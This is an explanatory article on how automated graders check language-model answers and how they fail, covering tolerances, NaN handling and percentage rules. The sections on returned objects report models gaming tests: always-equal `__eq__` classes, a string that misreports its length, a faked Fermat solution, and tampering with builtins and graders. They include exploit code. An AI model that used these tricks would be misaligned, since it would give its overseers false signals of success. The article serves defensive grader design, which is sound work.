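# Weak equality and answer matching in automated graders

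## How an automated grader compares an answer with the reference

An automated grader is a program that decides whether a language model's output is correct. Many papers call it a verifier or checker. Researchers use graders to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to reward models during training. In the simplest case, each question has a stored solution, called the reference answer or gold answer, and the grader checks whether the model's answer equals it.

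Checking an answer like the integer 71 against the reference is nearly trivial. But models put their answers inside long passages of text or code, and the same value can be written in many ways, so a grader needs rules for what counts as the answer and what counts as equal. A grader will fail correct answers if its rules are too strict and pass wrong ones if they are too loose, and a model in training may learn to produce the wrong answers that pass.

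### From output to verdict

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical grader that works in three steps. It first extracts the final answer, a substring of the longer output. It then normalizes that answer into a standard form, for example by deleting spaces and units. Finally, it compares the result with the reference, which has usually gone through some normalization of its own, and returns pass or fail.

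*Math-Verify*, Hugging Face's open-source grader for mathematics, searches the output with a list of text patterns, starting with the most specific. Where a pattern fits in several places, it tries the last one first. It converts the text it finds into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. Two answers match if their normalized strings are identical, their numerical values agree to a set precision, or SymPy can simplify the difference between them to zero. Other graders also run several checks in sequence. The one in *Omni-R1* (2026) tries numeric matching first, then symbolic equivalence, then a cautious comparison of text, on the principle that the most reliable applicable check should decide.

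Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a model's output ends with "so the result is 0.5". The answer is right, but whether it passes depends on the grader.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) contains a grader that, by default, searches the last 300 characters for the word "Answer" followed by a colon. This output has no such phrase, so extraction fails, and the program compares a placeholder for an invalid answer with 1/2 and returns a fail. If the model had written "Answer: 0.5", extraction would have worked, but the output would still have failed because this grader compares strings and its normalization rules do not turn 0.5 into 1/2.

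A more permissive extractor gets past the first obstacle. For grade-school arithmetic, the training library XTuner offers a "strict" method that requires a number after a fixed marker and a "flexible" method that takes the last number in the text. The flexible method would find 0.5. Whether 0.5 is then accepted depends on the comparison. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) lists this pair, a reference of 1/2 and a boxed answer of 0.5, as one that fails under string comparison and passes under symbolic comparison. Sometimes the installed software determines which comparison is used. The reward parser in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, compares answers symbolically if the Math-Verify package is present and as plain strings if it is not.

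These choices can change a benchmark score substantially. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* applied three graders to the same 4,000 outputs of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on competition problems. A grader that looked only for the "Answer:" line gave a score of 18.55 percent. Adding a search for boxed answers raised the score to 78.15 percent, and symbolic comparison raised it to 96.35 percent.

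Permissive extraction can misread the reference, however. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* also falls back on the last number in the text, and it applies the same extraction function to the reference. If the stored reference is a bare 1/2, the last number in it is 2. The grader then compares a correct answer of 0.5 with 2 and fails it, but passes an output ending "so the result is 2".

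Code tasks are graded in the same steps. Suppose the task is to write a function `half(n)` that returns half of its input, and the test is the Python line `assert half(1) == 0.5`. The grader extracts the program from the model's output, runs it and calls `half(1)`. The object that the function returns serves as the extracted answer, and the 0.5 in the test line is the reference. There is often no normalization step. The `==` operator compares the two values, and `assert` raises an error only if the comparison is false, which the grader counts as a fail. A function that returns the exact fraction `Fraction(1, 2)` passes because Python treats that object as equal to 0.5, but one that returns the text `"0.5"` fails.

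### False acceptance, false rejection and weak comparison

A grader can go wrong in two directions. It makes a false acceptance (a false positive) when it passes a wrong answer, and a false rejection (a false negative) when it fails a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{answer wrong}), \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{answer correct}).$$

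Many studies report precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, instead of the false acceptance rate. Precision depends on how often the model is right as well as on the grader. For example, a grader with a false acceptance rate of 1 percent and a false rejection rate of 14 percent will pass 430 of 500 correct answers and 5 of 500 wrong ones, a precision of about 99 percent. With 100 correct and 900 wrong answers, the same grader passes 86 and 9, and its precision drops to about 91 percent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports precision above 99 percent and an average recall of 86 percent for rule-based math graders. That recall implies a false rejection rate of 14 percent, but the false acceptance rate can't be calculated from the precision without knowing the share of wrong answers in the sample.

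Measuring either rate also requires an independent way to know which answers are correct. Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to label answers and compared its labels with human judgments on 1,000 examples. Xin avoids labels by rewriting a reference answer. A grader that rejects a rewrite with the same meaning has made a false rejection, and one that accepts a rewrite with a different meaning has made a false acceptance. Xin also records crashes and timeouts separately from verdicts, because a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all.

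For a given question and reference, a comparison's accepted set is the set of all answers it passes. A comparison is weak if its accepted set contains at least one wrong answer. If a question asks for the exact value 1/2 and the grader passes anything within 0.01 of it, the accepted set is the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, which contains one correct value and infinitely many wrong ones. A wrong answer can enter the accepted set at any step of the comparison. The ModelScope grader's final step correctly matches 2 with 2, but the error comes from how it reads the reference. That grader also fails the correct answer 0.5, so a comparison can be both weak and too strict.

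A comparison is weak if it would accept some wrong answers. The false acceptance rate measures only how often it accepted wrong answers in a particular sample, so a weak comparison can have a rate of zero if no model in that sample gave a wrong answer it would accept.

### What mathematics asks of equality

Mathematical equality is reflexive (every $a$ equals itself), symmetric (if $a = b$, then $b = a$) and transitive (if $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$). Any relation with all three properties sorts objects into separate classes whose members are interchangeable. This would be convenient for a grader, because every correct form would lie in one class and every wrong answer outside it, so it would not matter whether the stored reference was 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4.

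A grader that compares numbers within a tolerance counts them as equal if they differ by no more than that amount. This kind of equality is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 0.500 equals 0.508 and 0.508 equals 0.516, but 0.500 does not equal 0.516 because they differ by 0.016. The documentation of Guava, Google's Java library, gives this as the reason its own tolerance-based comparison is unsuitable for defining when two objects are equal.

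A question with the answer 1/3 may have the reference 0.33 in one dataset and 1/3 in another. With the same tolerance of 0.01, the answer 0.322 passes against 0.33 and fails against 1/3. Rounding the reference down shifts the accepted range, so it includes more wrong answers below 1/3. Graders still use tolerances because computers store most decimals only approximately. In Python, for example, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false.

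Real graders also violate the other two properties. A reflexive grader would match every reference answer to itself, but Xin cites an earlier finding that one standard evaluation program did this for only about 94 percent of them. Such errors cause false rejections.

Hugging Face deliberately made Math-Verify's comparison asymmetric. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the model answers with the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify passes the answer. If the reference is the interval and the model answers with the inequality, Math-Verify fails it. The developers explain that a problem may ask the model to solve an inequality, and with a symmetric comparison the model could get the reward by copying the inequality from the question without solving it.

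That example also shows the limits of equality as a standard, because an expression can equal the reference and still fail to answer the question. Someone who is asked to compute 17 × 23 and writes "17 × 23" has given an expression with the right value but has not computed it. A grader that checked mathematical equality perfectly would pass that response, so even a perfect equality check can be a weak comparison for some tasks.

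### Graders as rewards

Graders took on a second role with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a way of training language models in which a grader's verdict is the reward. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model in training, called the policy, produces a group of responses to one question, and the grader gives each of them a reward of 1 or 0. In the common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), training then raises the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage,

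$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and a negative advantage lowers the probability. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Suppose that all eight responses in a group are wrong and the grader passes one of them by mistake. That response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38. The formula contains no term for whether the verdict was right, so the update favors the falsely accepted answer just as it would have favored a correct one.

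RLVR also requires many more graders. A large set of math problems can share one comparison function, but each programming task needs its own tests, with their own inputs and expected values. Huang and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, writing a comprehensive set of rules by hand takes time and expertise, and careful rules still miss equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A language model can draft a test suite or a comparison function in seconds, which makes it the obvious choice when a training run needs thousands of graders, but the graders it writes are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi list who or what wrote a grader among the factors that determine which way it errs. A grader written by a model is still an ordinary program with a fixed set of accepted answers, whereas a model acting as the judge reads each answer itself and has no explicit comparison rule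 to inspect.

### Other ways for a wrong answer to pass

A wrong program can pass for reasons unrelated to the comparison. The function `half(n)` from the earlier example shows the differences.

A function `half` that ignores its input and always returns 0.5 passes the test `assert half(1) == 0.5`. The comparison is correct, so no change to it would catch the error. The test misses the error because it checks only one input, and a second test, `assert half(4) == 2`, would catch it.

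A program can tamper with the test harness, the code that runs the tests and collects their results, by overwriting the test file or by ending the process with a success signal before Python reaches the assert line. The comparison that the grader's author wrote then never runs, and the remedy is to keep the program from accessing the harness. Gupta and Joshi likewise treat access to the grader or its environment as a separate source of error. They add another, a wrong reference answer, which makes even a perfect comparison reward wrong answers.

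A weak comparison can accept a wrong answer even when the test input is suitable, the reference is right and nobody has touched the harness. Suppose someone worried about rounding writes `assert abs(half(1) - 0.5) < 1`. A function that returns 0 would pass, because Python evaluates the condition as written and 0.5 is less than 1. More test inputs may expose such a function, but the test will still accept wrong values for this input until someone rewrites the condition.

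The line between weak equality and tampering is less clear than these examples suggest. In Python, an object's class can define what `==` does. The object on the left of `half(1) == 0.5` comes from the program under test, so that program can also supply the definition of `==` used in the comparison.

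## Returned objects that redefine equality

A submitted program can supply its own definition of `==` by returning an object of a class it defines. The class needs a method, a function attached to its objects, named `__eq__`. Five lines are enough for the task `half(n)`. The last line below is the grader's test.

```python
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def half(n):
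    return Anything()

assert half(1) == 0.5
```

The assertion passes even though the object has no numeric value. `assert half(1) == 0.7` and `assert half(1) == "banana"` would also pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) call this an always-equal object in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. It violates transitivity much more severely than a numeric tolerance does, because 0.5 equals the object and the object equals 0.7, but 0.5 does not equal 0.7.

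*ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that gives models tests no honest solution can pass, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 put an error code inside a wrapper class whose objects compared equal to any string. As a result, consecutive assertions that the code equaled "custom_code" and then "wrong_code" both passed.

### How Python evaluates `==`

The Python documentation's *Data model* gives the procedure for a comparison `a == b`:

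1. Python calls the `__eq__` method of the left operand, `a`, with `b` as its argument. There is one exception. If the class of `b` is a subclass of the class of `a`, meaning that it extends that class and inherits its methods, Python starts with the method of `b`.
2. The method can return the special value `NotImplemented`, which means that it has no rule for this pair of objects. Any other return value is the result of the comparison.
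3. After a `NotImplemented`, Python calls the other operand's `__eq__` with the operands swapped. This is the reflected call.
4. If both methods return `NotImplemented`, Python checks whether `a` and `b` are the same object in memory.

In the example, the left operand is an `Anything` object, so Python runs the submitted method, gets `True` and stops at step 2. The method does not use the 0.5. The assertion would also pass if the method returned almost any other object, because `assert` converts the result to a truth value and most Python objects count as true.

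The reflected call is useful when only one operand's class can make the comparison. For example, `0.5 == Fraction(1, 2)` is true only because of this call. The method of `float`, Python's class for decimal numbers, has no rule for fractions, so Python runs the method of `Fraction`, which does. A class that defines no equality of its own inherits a method from `object`, the base of all other classes. That method returns `True` if the two operands are the same object and `NotImplemented` otherwise, which, according to a message on Python's bug tracker, gives the other operand's method a chance to return `True`. Python's designers built this procedure for classes written to cooperate, so a grader that uses `==` on a submitted object relies on that object's class being written that way.

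### Swapping the operands or testing for inequality

Someone who notices the problem might write `assert 0.5 == half(1)` to put the trusted number on the left. Python then tries the `__eq__` method of `float` first. That method doesn't handle `Anything` objects and returns `NotImplemented`, so Python makes the reflected call, which runs the submitted method anyway. The tutorial *identity vs equality* shows the same behavior for integers, using a class for temperatures.

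The program can also extend `float` itself:

```python
class Half(float):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

`Half(0)` stores the number 0 and otherwise works like any float. `Half` is a subclass of `float`, so when Python compares the object with 0.5, it calls `Half`'s equality method first, even if the object is on the right. Python never runs the `float` method, which would return `False`.

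A grader is a little harder to fool if it tests for inequality, returning a fail when `result != expected`. Python's `!=` operator runs a separate method, `__ne__`. The version that `Anything` inherits from `object` calls `__eq__` and inverts the answer, so `Anything() != 0.5` is false and the wrong result still passes. But `float`, `int`, `str` and `list` each define their own `__ne__`, and `Half` inherits the one from `float`, which compares the stored numbers. `Half(0) == 0.5` and `Half(0) != 0.5` are both true, so the grader rejects the object. A program can get around this by also defining `__ne__`, which takes two more lines.

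Some tasks have several acceptable answers, and the grader checks whether the result is among them. If the answers are in a list, Python compares the result with each one using `==`, and an always-equal object matches the first. If they are in a set, Python first computes the result's hash, a number derived from the object's contents. A class that defines `__eq__` but not `__hash__` has no hash, so the lookup raises an error. A program could define a hash too, but a set lookup compares only objects whose hashes match, so the program would need the hash of an accepted answer. Sets weren't designed to provide this protection, and it isn't available for answers that are themselves lists, which Python can't store in a set.

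A grader can also compare the result with a new object that nothing should equal. `Anything()` fails this check, but GPT-5's wrapper would have passed because it equaled only strings.

### Overrides in solutions to Python puzzles

Evidence on how often models return objects that redefine equality comes mainly from programming puzzles, in a format that *Programming Puzzles* (2021) introduced. A puzzle is a Python function `f`, and a solution is any input that makes `f` return `True`. The solver may submit a second function, `g`, that computes the input, so the test is whether `f(g())` is true. The puzzle needs no stored reference answer because `f` contains the conditions an answer must meet. In *ACES* (2023), a language model wrote both functions, including `f`, which grades the answer.

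A later evaluation used the ACES method to generate 250 hard puzzles, mostly with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. About 80 open-weight models attempted each puzzle 10 times. The prompt showed two honest solutions and asked for a "correct, efficient implementation", without mentioning exploits.

Many models submitted exploits anyway. The researchers labeled about 70 of them by hand, and the most common kind was a class that overrode special methods, the double-underscore methods that Python's operators and built-in functions call. Some were always-equal objects like `Anything`, while others changed different operations. One model returned a number-like object whose subtraction always gave 0, which would also defeat a test such as `abs(result - 0.5) < 0.01`. Another returned an object whose arithmetic always gave NaN, the "not a number"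 value that is unequal even to itself.

One puzzle required a three-character string that occurs more than eight times in the digits of 8^2888. There are only 1,000 strings of three digits, so a program could have tried them all. One model instead returned the text "8" in a string subclass whose `__len__` method always returned 3. Python's `count` method read the stored text and found many 8s, while `len` used the override. The `==` in `len(s) == 3` correctly compared two ordinary integers, but `len` had returned 3 for a one-character string.

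Another puzzle required positive integers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus searched several exponents, wrote in its reasoning that the theorem rules out a solution, and then created a class that defined its own arithmetic. Raising a "regular" object to a power gave an object tagged R, and adding two of those gave one tagged S. Raising a "special" object to a power also gave one tagged S. Equality compared only the tags, so the equation held for two regular objects and a special one. The class also defined `>` so that every object was greater than zero.

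The evaluation also found exploits that left the returned value alone and changed what `f` ran. Programs replaced the hash function in a standard module, redefined Python's built-in functions, altered the default arguments of `f`, or overwrote global variables that `f` reads. When given a graph with too few paths, DeepSeek-R1-0528 enlarged the graph and then solved the new puzzle without further tampering. These exploits tamper with the grader's environment, so a perfect equality check would not have stopped them. The published totals combine these exploits with the overrides, so the totals are an upper limit on how often models used overrides.

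Ten to fifteen models produced nearly all the exploits, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was among those that produced the most. Exploits made up more than 10 percent of its apparent solutions. Most of its lead over older models disappeared once the researchers removed them, though it was still strong at solving problems without them.

In model families with both reasoning and non-reasoning variants, the reasoning variant produced 2.0 to 22.8 times as many exploits, with a median of about 3.5. The highest ratio compares 5 exploits from Phi-4 with 114 from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, in 2,500 attempts each (0.2 and 4.6 percent), so five more exploits from Phi-4 would have halved it. The direction of the difference is better supported than its size, because the reasoning variant produced more exploits in every family compared.

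Some of the puzzles had no solution, as the Fermat example shows, because the language model that wrote `f` made a mistake or set an impossible condition. Only an exploit can pass such a puzzle, so the same models would probably use exploits less often on solvable puzzles. No model replied that a puzzle was impossible, but the prompt instructed them to respond only in code, which gave them little opportunity to say so.

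The counts also depend on a detector that reads the submitted code without running it. Among other things, it flags any class that defines one of about 60 special methods. It made no mistakes on 70 exploits and 26 clean solutions, though the researchers had also used hand-labeled examples to refine it. Even if the 26 clean solutions were a fresh random sample, zero errors among them would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 11 percent. The detector would wrongly flag a program that defines `__lt__` to order tasks by priority. A filter that looks for definitions of special methods would also miss `unittest.mock.ANY`, an always-equal object included with Python for tests where an argument's value does not matter. A program can import and return this object without defining a class.

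Hu and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting a submission as an exploit only if a detector found a known mechanism in the code, the submission passed the ordinary tests, and it failed a second grader that those mechanisms could not fool. The detector alone would also count code that never runs or that an otherwise correct solution did not need. Always-equal objects were one of the three mechanisms they studied, although other exploits became more common in their training runs.

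*Djinn* (2025), from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, separates exploits by type, so it is a natural place to look for the rate of equality overrides. It contains 741 coding problems with 26 exploit types, and each type has its own deliberately insecure grader that should accept that exploit and reject the others. None of the types named in the results of EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* is an equality override. The closest is "verifier logic override", but the name suggests changing the grader's logic rather than returning a deceptive object. Users can add their own types to Djinn, so they could measure the rate by pairing a grader that applies `==` directly to the submitted object with a secure one that does not.

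### Type checks

The simplest fixes restrict what kind of object the grader will compare. The table shows how four comparisons treat seven results. The first four results are wrong answers, and the last three contain the right values. In the last column, the grader converts the result to JSON (a text format for numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries) and reads it back before comparing it.

| Expected | Returned | `==` alone | `isinstance`, then `==` | Exact type, then `==` | JSON, then `==` |
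|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0.5` | `Anything()` | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| `0.5` | `Half(0)` | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `[0.5]` | `[Anything()]` | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `1` | `True` | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| `3` | `numpy.int64(3)` | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| `{"a": 2}` | `Counter("aa")` | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| `[1, 2]` | `(1, 2)` | fail | fail | fail | pass |

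`isinstance(result, float)` is true for any instance of `float` or a subclass, so it stops `Anything` but not `Half`. It also accepts an object of an unrelated class whose `__class__` attribute returns `float`, because `isinstance` checks that attribute when the real type does not match. If a task requires the submission to define the expected class itself, such as a `Vector`, the submission can also customize how `isinstance` treats that class, through a method called `__instancecheck__`, and make the check succeed for any object.

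The row with `True` involves no override. In Python, `True` is a special kind of integer that equals 1, and `False` equals 0. If the task is to count the vowels in a word, a program that returns only whether there are any will pass every test in which the right count is 0 or 1. Checking that the answer is an integer does not catch this, because `isinstance(True, int)` is true. `42 == 42.0` is also true, but this is usually harmless, and graders often depend on it.

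An exact check, `type(result) is type(expected)`, rejects `True` for 1 and `Half(0)` for 0.5. Once the check confirms that both values are ordinary floats, `==` can run only the built-in method. For single numbers and strings, this prevents a returned object from redefining equality. But the exact check also rejects correct answers of a slightly different type. For example, `half(4)` may return the integer 2 where the test has 2.0. Programs that use NumPy, the standard library for numerical work in Python, often return NumPy's own integer and floating-point types. Its usual floating-point type is a subclass of `float`, so it passes the `isinstance` check but fails the exact one. Its integer types are not subclasses of `int` and fail both. `Counter`, the usual tool for counting items, returns a subclass of `dict`, which the exact check rejects when the test has an ordinary dictionary.

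An exact `list` can still hold always-equal objects. Python compares two lists element by element with `==`, so their overridden equality method runs inside the built-in comparison. The grader therefore has to check every element, including those in nested lists and both the keys and values of dictionaries. The original puzzle dataset had a similar safeguard outside the puzzles. Its documentation, *Summary of Puzzles and Codex solutions*, told users to pass each candidate answer through `type_check` before certifying it, a step that is lost when someone copies only the functions `f` and `g`.

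If a result passes a complete recursive check, every value in it is of a known built-in class. The grader's author can then decide whether `(1, 2)` should count as `[1, 2]`. Python treats a tuple and a list as unequal, so a strict grader rejects a program that returns the right numbers in a different container from the expected answer. This is a false rejection unless the task specified the container. Tasks whose answers are trees or other custom structures need a different approach, such as reading out the stored values and comparing them.

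All these checks share a weakness if they run in the same process as the submitted program. The program can replace `isinstance` or `type` with its own function before the grader calls it. A background thread could also put a new object into a returned list between the check and the comparison.

### Comparing plain data in a separate process

Converting the result to plain data removes any equality override, so the grader doesn't have to detect it. JSON can represent the number stored in a `Half` object but not its methods, so `Half(0)` becomes the text `0.0`, and the grader reads back an ordinary float that does not equal 0.5. `Anything()` has no JSON form, so the conversion raises an error. A submitted class can contain methods that influence the conversion, but they can only change the resulting data, which must still match the expected answer to pass.

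Where the comparison runs also matters. Hu and colleagues' strict grader defeats always-equal objects by calling the submitted function in an isolated subprocess and comparing normalized strings. If a grader instead compares strings inside the submission's own process, the submission can still control the result, because Python's `str()` runs the object's `__str__` method, which can return an object of a string subclass with its own `__eq__`. Text sent to another process as bytes arrives as an ordinary string. Comparing strings also lets a program that returns the wrong type pass, since the number 1 and the text "1" look the same.

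Djinn's secure grader runs the submitted code in a child process and compares the outputs in the main process, which the code can't alter. This also blocks changes to modules and built-in functions, since they affect only the child. The format used to send the outputs must carry only data, not behavior. Pickle, Python's own format for sending objects between processes, can rebuild objects with their classes' behavior, so an object such as `unittest.mock.ANY` still equals everything when it reaches the main process. Reading pickled data can also run functions that the sender chose.

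Running a program in a separate process does little if the program can find the expected answers. *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems* (2026) describes a grader that starts a fresh subprocess, sends it a JSON list of function calls, and reads the results from a single marked line of output. It then compares each value with one from a brute-force calculation. A program could print a marked line itself, but it would still need the right values, which the list of calls does not contain. The paper still calls its grader "an integrity check on a cooperative proposer, not an adversarial sandbox".

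EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives an example in which the equality check works correctly but the submitted program can change the expected answer. The insecure grader passes an input to the program, then computes the expected output from the same input. The program can therefore change the input to one whose answer it already has. For instance, a function that should sum a list could empty the list and return 0, and the grader would then also get 0 from the empty list. If the program runs in another process and receives only a copy, its changes don't affect the grader's input.

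JSON introduces its own errors. It has no tuple type, so tuples become lists. If the grader converts only the result, a correct tuple becomes a list and fails the comparison with the expected tuple. If the grader converts both sides, the correct tuple passes, but so does a list in a task that required a tuple. JSON keys are always strings, so converting both sides also makes a dictionary with the key `1` match one with the key `"1"`. `True` still equals `1` after the round trip, unless the grader adds an exact type check.

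Python's standard JSON converter also rejects sets, complex numbers and NumPy integers. A grader's author can avoid these false rejections by adding a few conversion rules, such as calling NumPy's `item()` method to get an ordinary Python number or sending a set as a list labelled as a set. These rules are safest to run in the child process, because they may call methods defined in the submitted program.

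A grader can check puzzles the same way, even though they have no reference answer. It would run `g` in a child process, convert the output to plain data, and run `f` on that data in a clean process. The string that misreported its length would become an ordinary "8" with length 1, and the objects that satisfied Fermat's equation would have no JSON form. Acceptance would then depend on the conditions written in `f`, including how close two numbers must be to count as equal.

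## Numeric tolerances and array comparisons

How large a difference a grader's tolerance allows, and whether that amount grows with the numbers, determines which wrong answers pass.

### Relative and absolute tolerance

An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, such as 0.01. A relative tolerance is a fraction of the numbers being compared, so 1 percent allows a difference of 0.01 for numbers near 1 and 10,000 for numbers near a million. Graders written in Python often call one of two library functions, which combine these tolerances differently.

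Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, proposed the function `math.isclose`, which is now in Python's standard library. It counts $a$ and $b$ as close if

$$|a-b| \le \max\bigl(\text{rel\_tol}\cdot\max(|a|,|b|),\ \text{abs\_tol}\bigr).$$

By default, rel_tol is 10⁻⁹ and abs_tol is 0, so only the relative part has any effect. NumPy's `isclose` uses

$$|a-b| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|b|,$$

with defaults of 10⁻⁵ for rtol and 10⁻⁸ for atol. A companion function, `allclose`, applies this test to every pair of elements in two arrays and returns true only if all of them pass.

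In NumPy's formula, only $b$ scales the tolerance, so the order of the arguments matters. With rtol at 10⁻⁴ and atol at 0, `isclose(9999, 10000)` is true because the difference equals the tolerance of 1, but `isclose(10000, 9999)` is false because the tolerance is now 0.9999. According to NumPy's documentation, $b$ is assumed to be the reference value. Barker thought an asymmetric test like this was best for checking whether a computed value is within some percentage of a known one, which is what a grader checks. He still made `math.isclose` symmetric because he expected symmetry to surprise fewer people.

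If a grader passes the submitted and reference numbers to a comparison function in the wrong order, the function calculates the tolerance as a percentage of the submitted number instead of the reference. This hardly matters at small tolerances, but at 50 percent with a reference of 10, the function accepts answers from 5 to 15 in the right order and from about 6.7 to 20 in the wrong one.

NumPy also adds the absolute and relative tolerances, while `math.isclose` takes the larger. Barker objected that when the two tolerances are similar, their sum is about twice what people expect. He was more concerned that the absolute tolerance overwhelms the relative tolerance when the numbers being compared are small.

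### Off-by-one answers to large integers

Suppose the reference is 10,000, the model answers 10,001, and the grader calls `math.isclose` with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The allowance is 0.0001 × 10,001 = 1.0001 and the difference is 1, so the wrong answer passes. An answer of 9,999 also passes, because the allowance is then exactly 1, equal to the difference.

The reference value at which off-by-one answers start to pass depends on whether the answer is too high or too low. The allowance is 10⁻⁴ times the larger of the answer and the reference. If the reference is 9,999, an answer of 10,000 passes because the allowance is 1, but 9,998 fails because the allowance is 0.9999. Answers that are one too low start to pass at a reference of 10,000. With the same relative tolerance, no absolute tolerance and the reference as the second argument, NumPy's formula has a threshold of 10,000 in both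 directions. In general, a relative tolerance of $t$ starts to accept errors of $k$ when the reference reaches about $k/t$. At a reference of one million, the 10⁻⁴ tolerance accepts every integer within 100.

Xin tested four graders on answers that were off by one. One grader, which had a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The other three rejected every off-by-one answer they judged. Because the results are grouped by powers of ten, they can't show whether the threshold was at 9,999 or 10,000 unless the sample included 9,999.

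The failing grader's overall false acceptance rate on these answers was 16.0 percent, but that rate depends entirely on how many large references the sample contained. On the AIME, an American competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, the same grader would accept no off-by-one answers. The wrong answers were altered references, not model outputs, so the test doesn't measure how often models make such errors, though a model that counts one case twice in a large counting problem would give an off-by-one answer.

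The grader for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical models from Alibaba, also uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. According to a comment in the code, the relative tolerance significantly affects results for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. A disabled rule next to the comment would have treated whole-number reference answers differently.

### The percentage option

The Qwen2.5-Math grader has an option for percentages, which is on by default. ModelScope's grader is a simplified version of that code in which the option is always on. It accepts a numeric answer that matches the reference, the reference divided by 100, or the reference multiplied by 100.

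With a reference of 0.5, the grader accepts 0.005, 0.5 and 50, and anything within about 0.01 percent of each. It accepts 50 because a model may write 50%, and the grader deletes the percent sign before comparing. But it never checks whether there was a percent sign, so if a question asks for a mass in kilograms and the answer is 0.5, a model that answers 50 passes despite being wrong by a factor of 100. Such errors are plausible in problems that mix meters with centimeters or dollars with cents. Because the grader deletes the sign, "0.5%", which equals 0.005, also passes as an exact match for 0.5.

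The percentage option also increases the number of wrong answers that the tolerance lets through. For a reference of 10,000, ModelScope's grader accepts the integer 100, the three integers from 9,999 to 10,001, and the 201 integers from 999,900 to 1,000,100. Only one of these 205 integers is correct. The option affects short AIME answers too, since the grader accepts 500 when the reference is 5.

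A grader could instead convert "50%" to 0.5 when it reads the answer and then make a single comparison. This fails if a question asks for a percentage and the stored reference is a bare 50, because the correct answer "50%" would become 0.5. The grader's author has to know which convention the dataset follows, or store the unit with the reference.

### Expected values smaller than the tolerance

An absolute tolerance is too loose when the expected value is smaller than the tolerance. For example, the charge of an electron is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. With NumPy's default settings, an answer of 0 passes, and so does 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is more than ten orders of magnitude too large. NumPy's documentation warns about this, noting that `isclose` treats 1e-9 and 2e-9 as close although one is twice the other.

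A program can pass an array comparison by returning all zeros if the expected values are small enough. If the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01, zeros pass whenever every expected value is below about 0.0101 in absolute value. `assertAlmostEqual` in Python's `unittest` library has the same weakness, because by default it rounds the difference to seven decimal places and compares the result with zero.

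A purely relative tolerance rejects an answer of 0 when the expected value is nonzero, but it is too strict when the expected value is 0. In Python, `math.sin(math.pi)` gives about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0, and `math.isclose` rejects it with default settings because no nonzero number is within the relative tolerance of 0. Barker accepted this deliberately, reasoning that a test against zero fails the first time, so its author notices and chooses a suitable absolute tolerance. A default absolute tolerance above zero could let wrong values pass unnoticed. His argument applies well to graders, since people who write them usually try a correct solution before a wrong one.

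### Not-a-number and infinity

Undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity give NaN, the "not a number" value. Any comparison of NaN with a number using `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` is false. This matters for a grader that looks for failures:

```python
if abs(result - expected) > tolerance:
    return "fail"
return "pass"
```

A grader that fails an answer only if `abs(result - expected) > tolerance` will pass a `result` of NaN whatever the expected value, because the difference is also NaN and `NaN > tolerance` is false. The condition `not abs(result - expected) <= tolerance` would make the grader fail NaN. The two conditions are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so testing the grader on ordinary numbers will not reveal the problem.

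A program can return NaN on purpose with `float("nan")`, or by accident when a calculation overflows. A grader that reads written answers with `float()` also converts the text "nan" into NaN. The puzzle solution described earlier, whose arithmetic always gave NaN, would also pass this test.

In an array, a single NaN can hide errors in other elements. A grader might fail an output if the largest error in the array exceeds the tolerance. NumPy's `max` returns NaN if any element is NaN, so one NaN hides every other error. The result of Python's built-in `max` depends on the order of the elements. It keeps the first value until it finds a greater one, and nothing is greater than NaN, so a NaN in first place hides every error after it.

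Both `isclose` functions treat two NaNs as unequal by default. NumPy's `equal_nan` option makes them equal, which a grader needs if the correct output contains NaN. With this option on, an all-NaN output passes if the reference calculation also produces NaN in every position, for instance because of a badly chosen test input.

Infinity causes a similar problem when a programmer copies only the formula of `math.isclose`. If `result` is infinite, the difference and the allowance are both infinite, and the comparison passes because infinity is less than or equal to itself. The library function avoids this by treating infinity as close only to itself.

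### Arrays of the wrong shape or length

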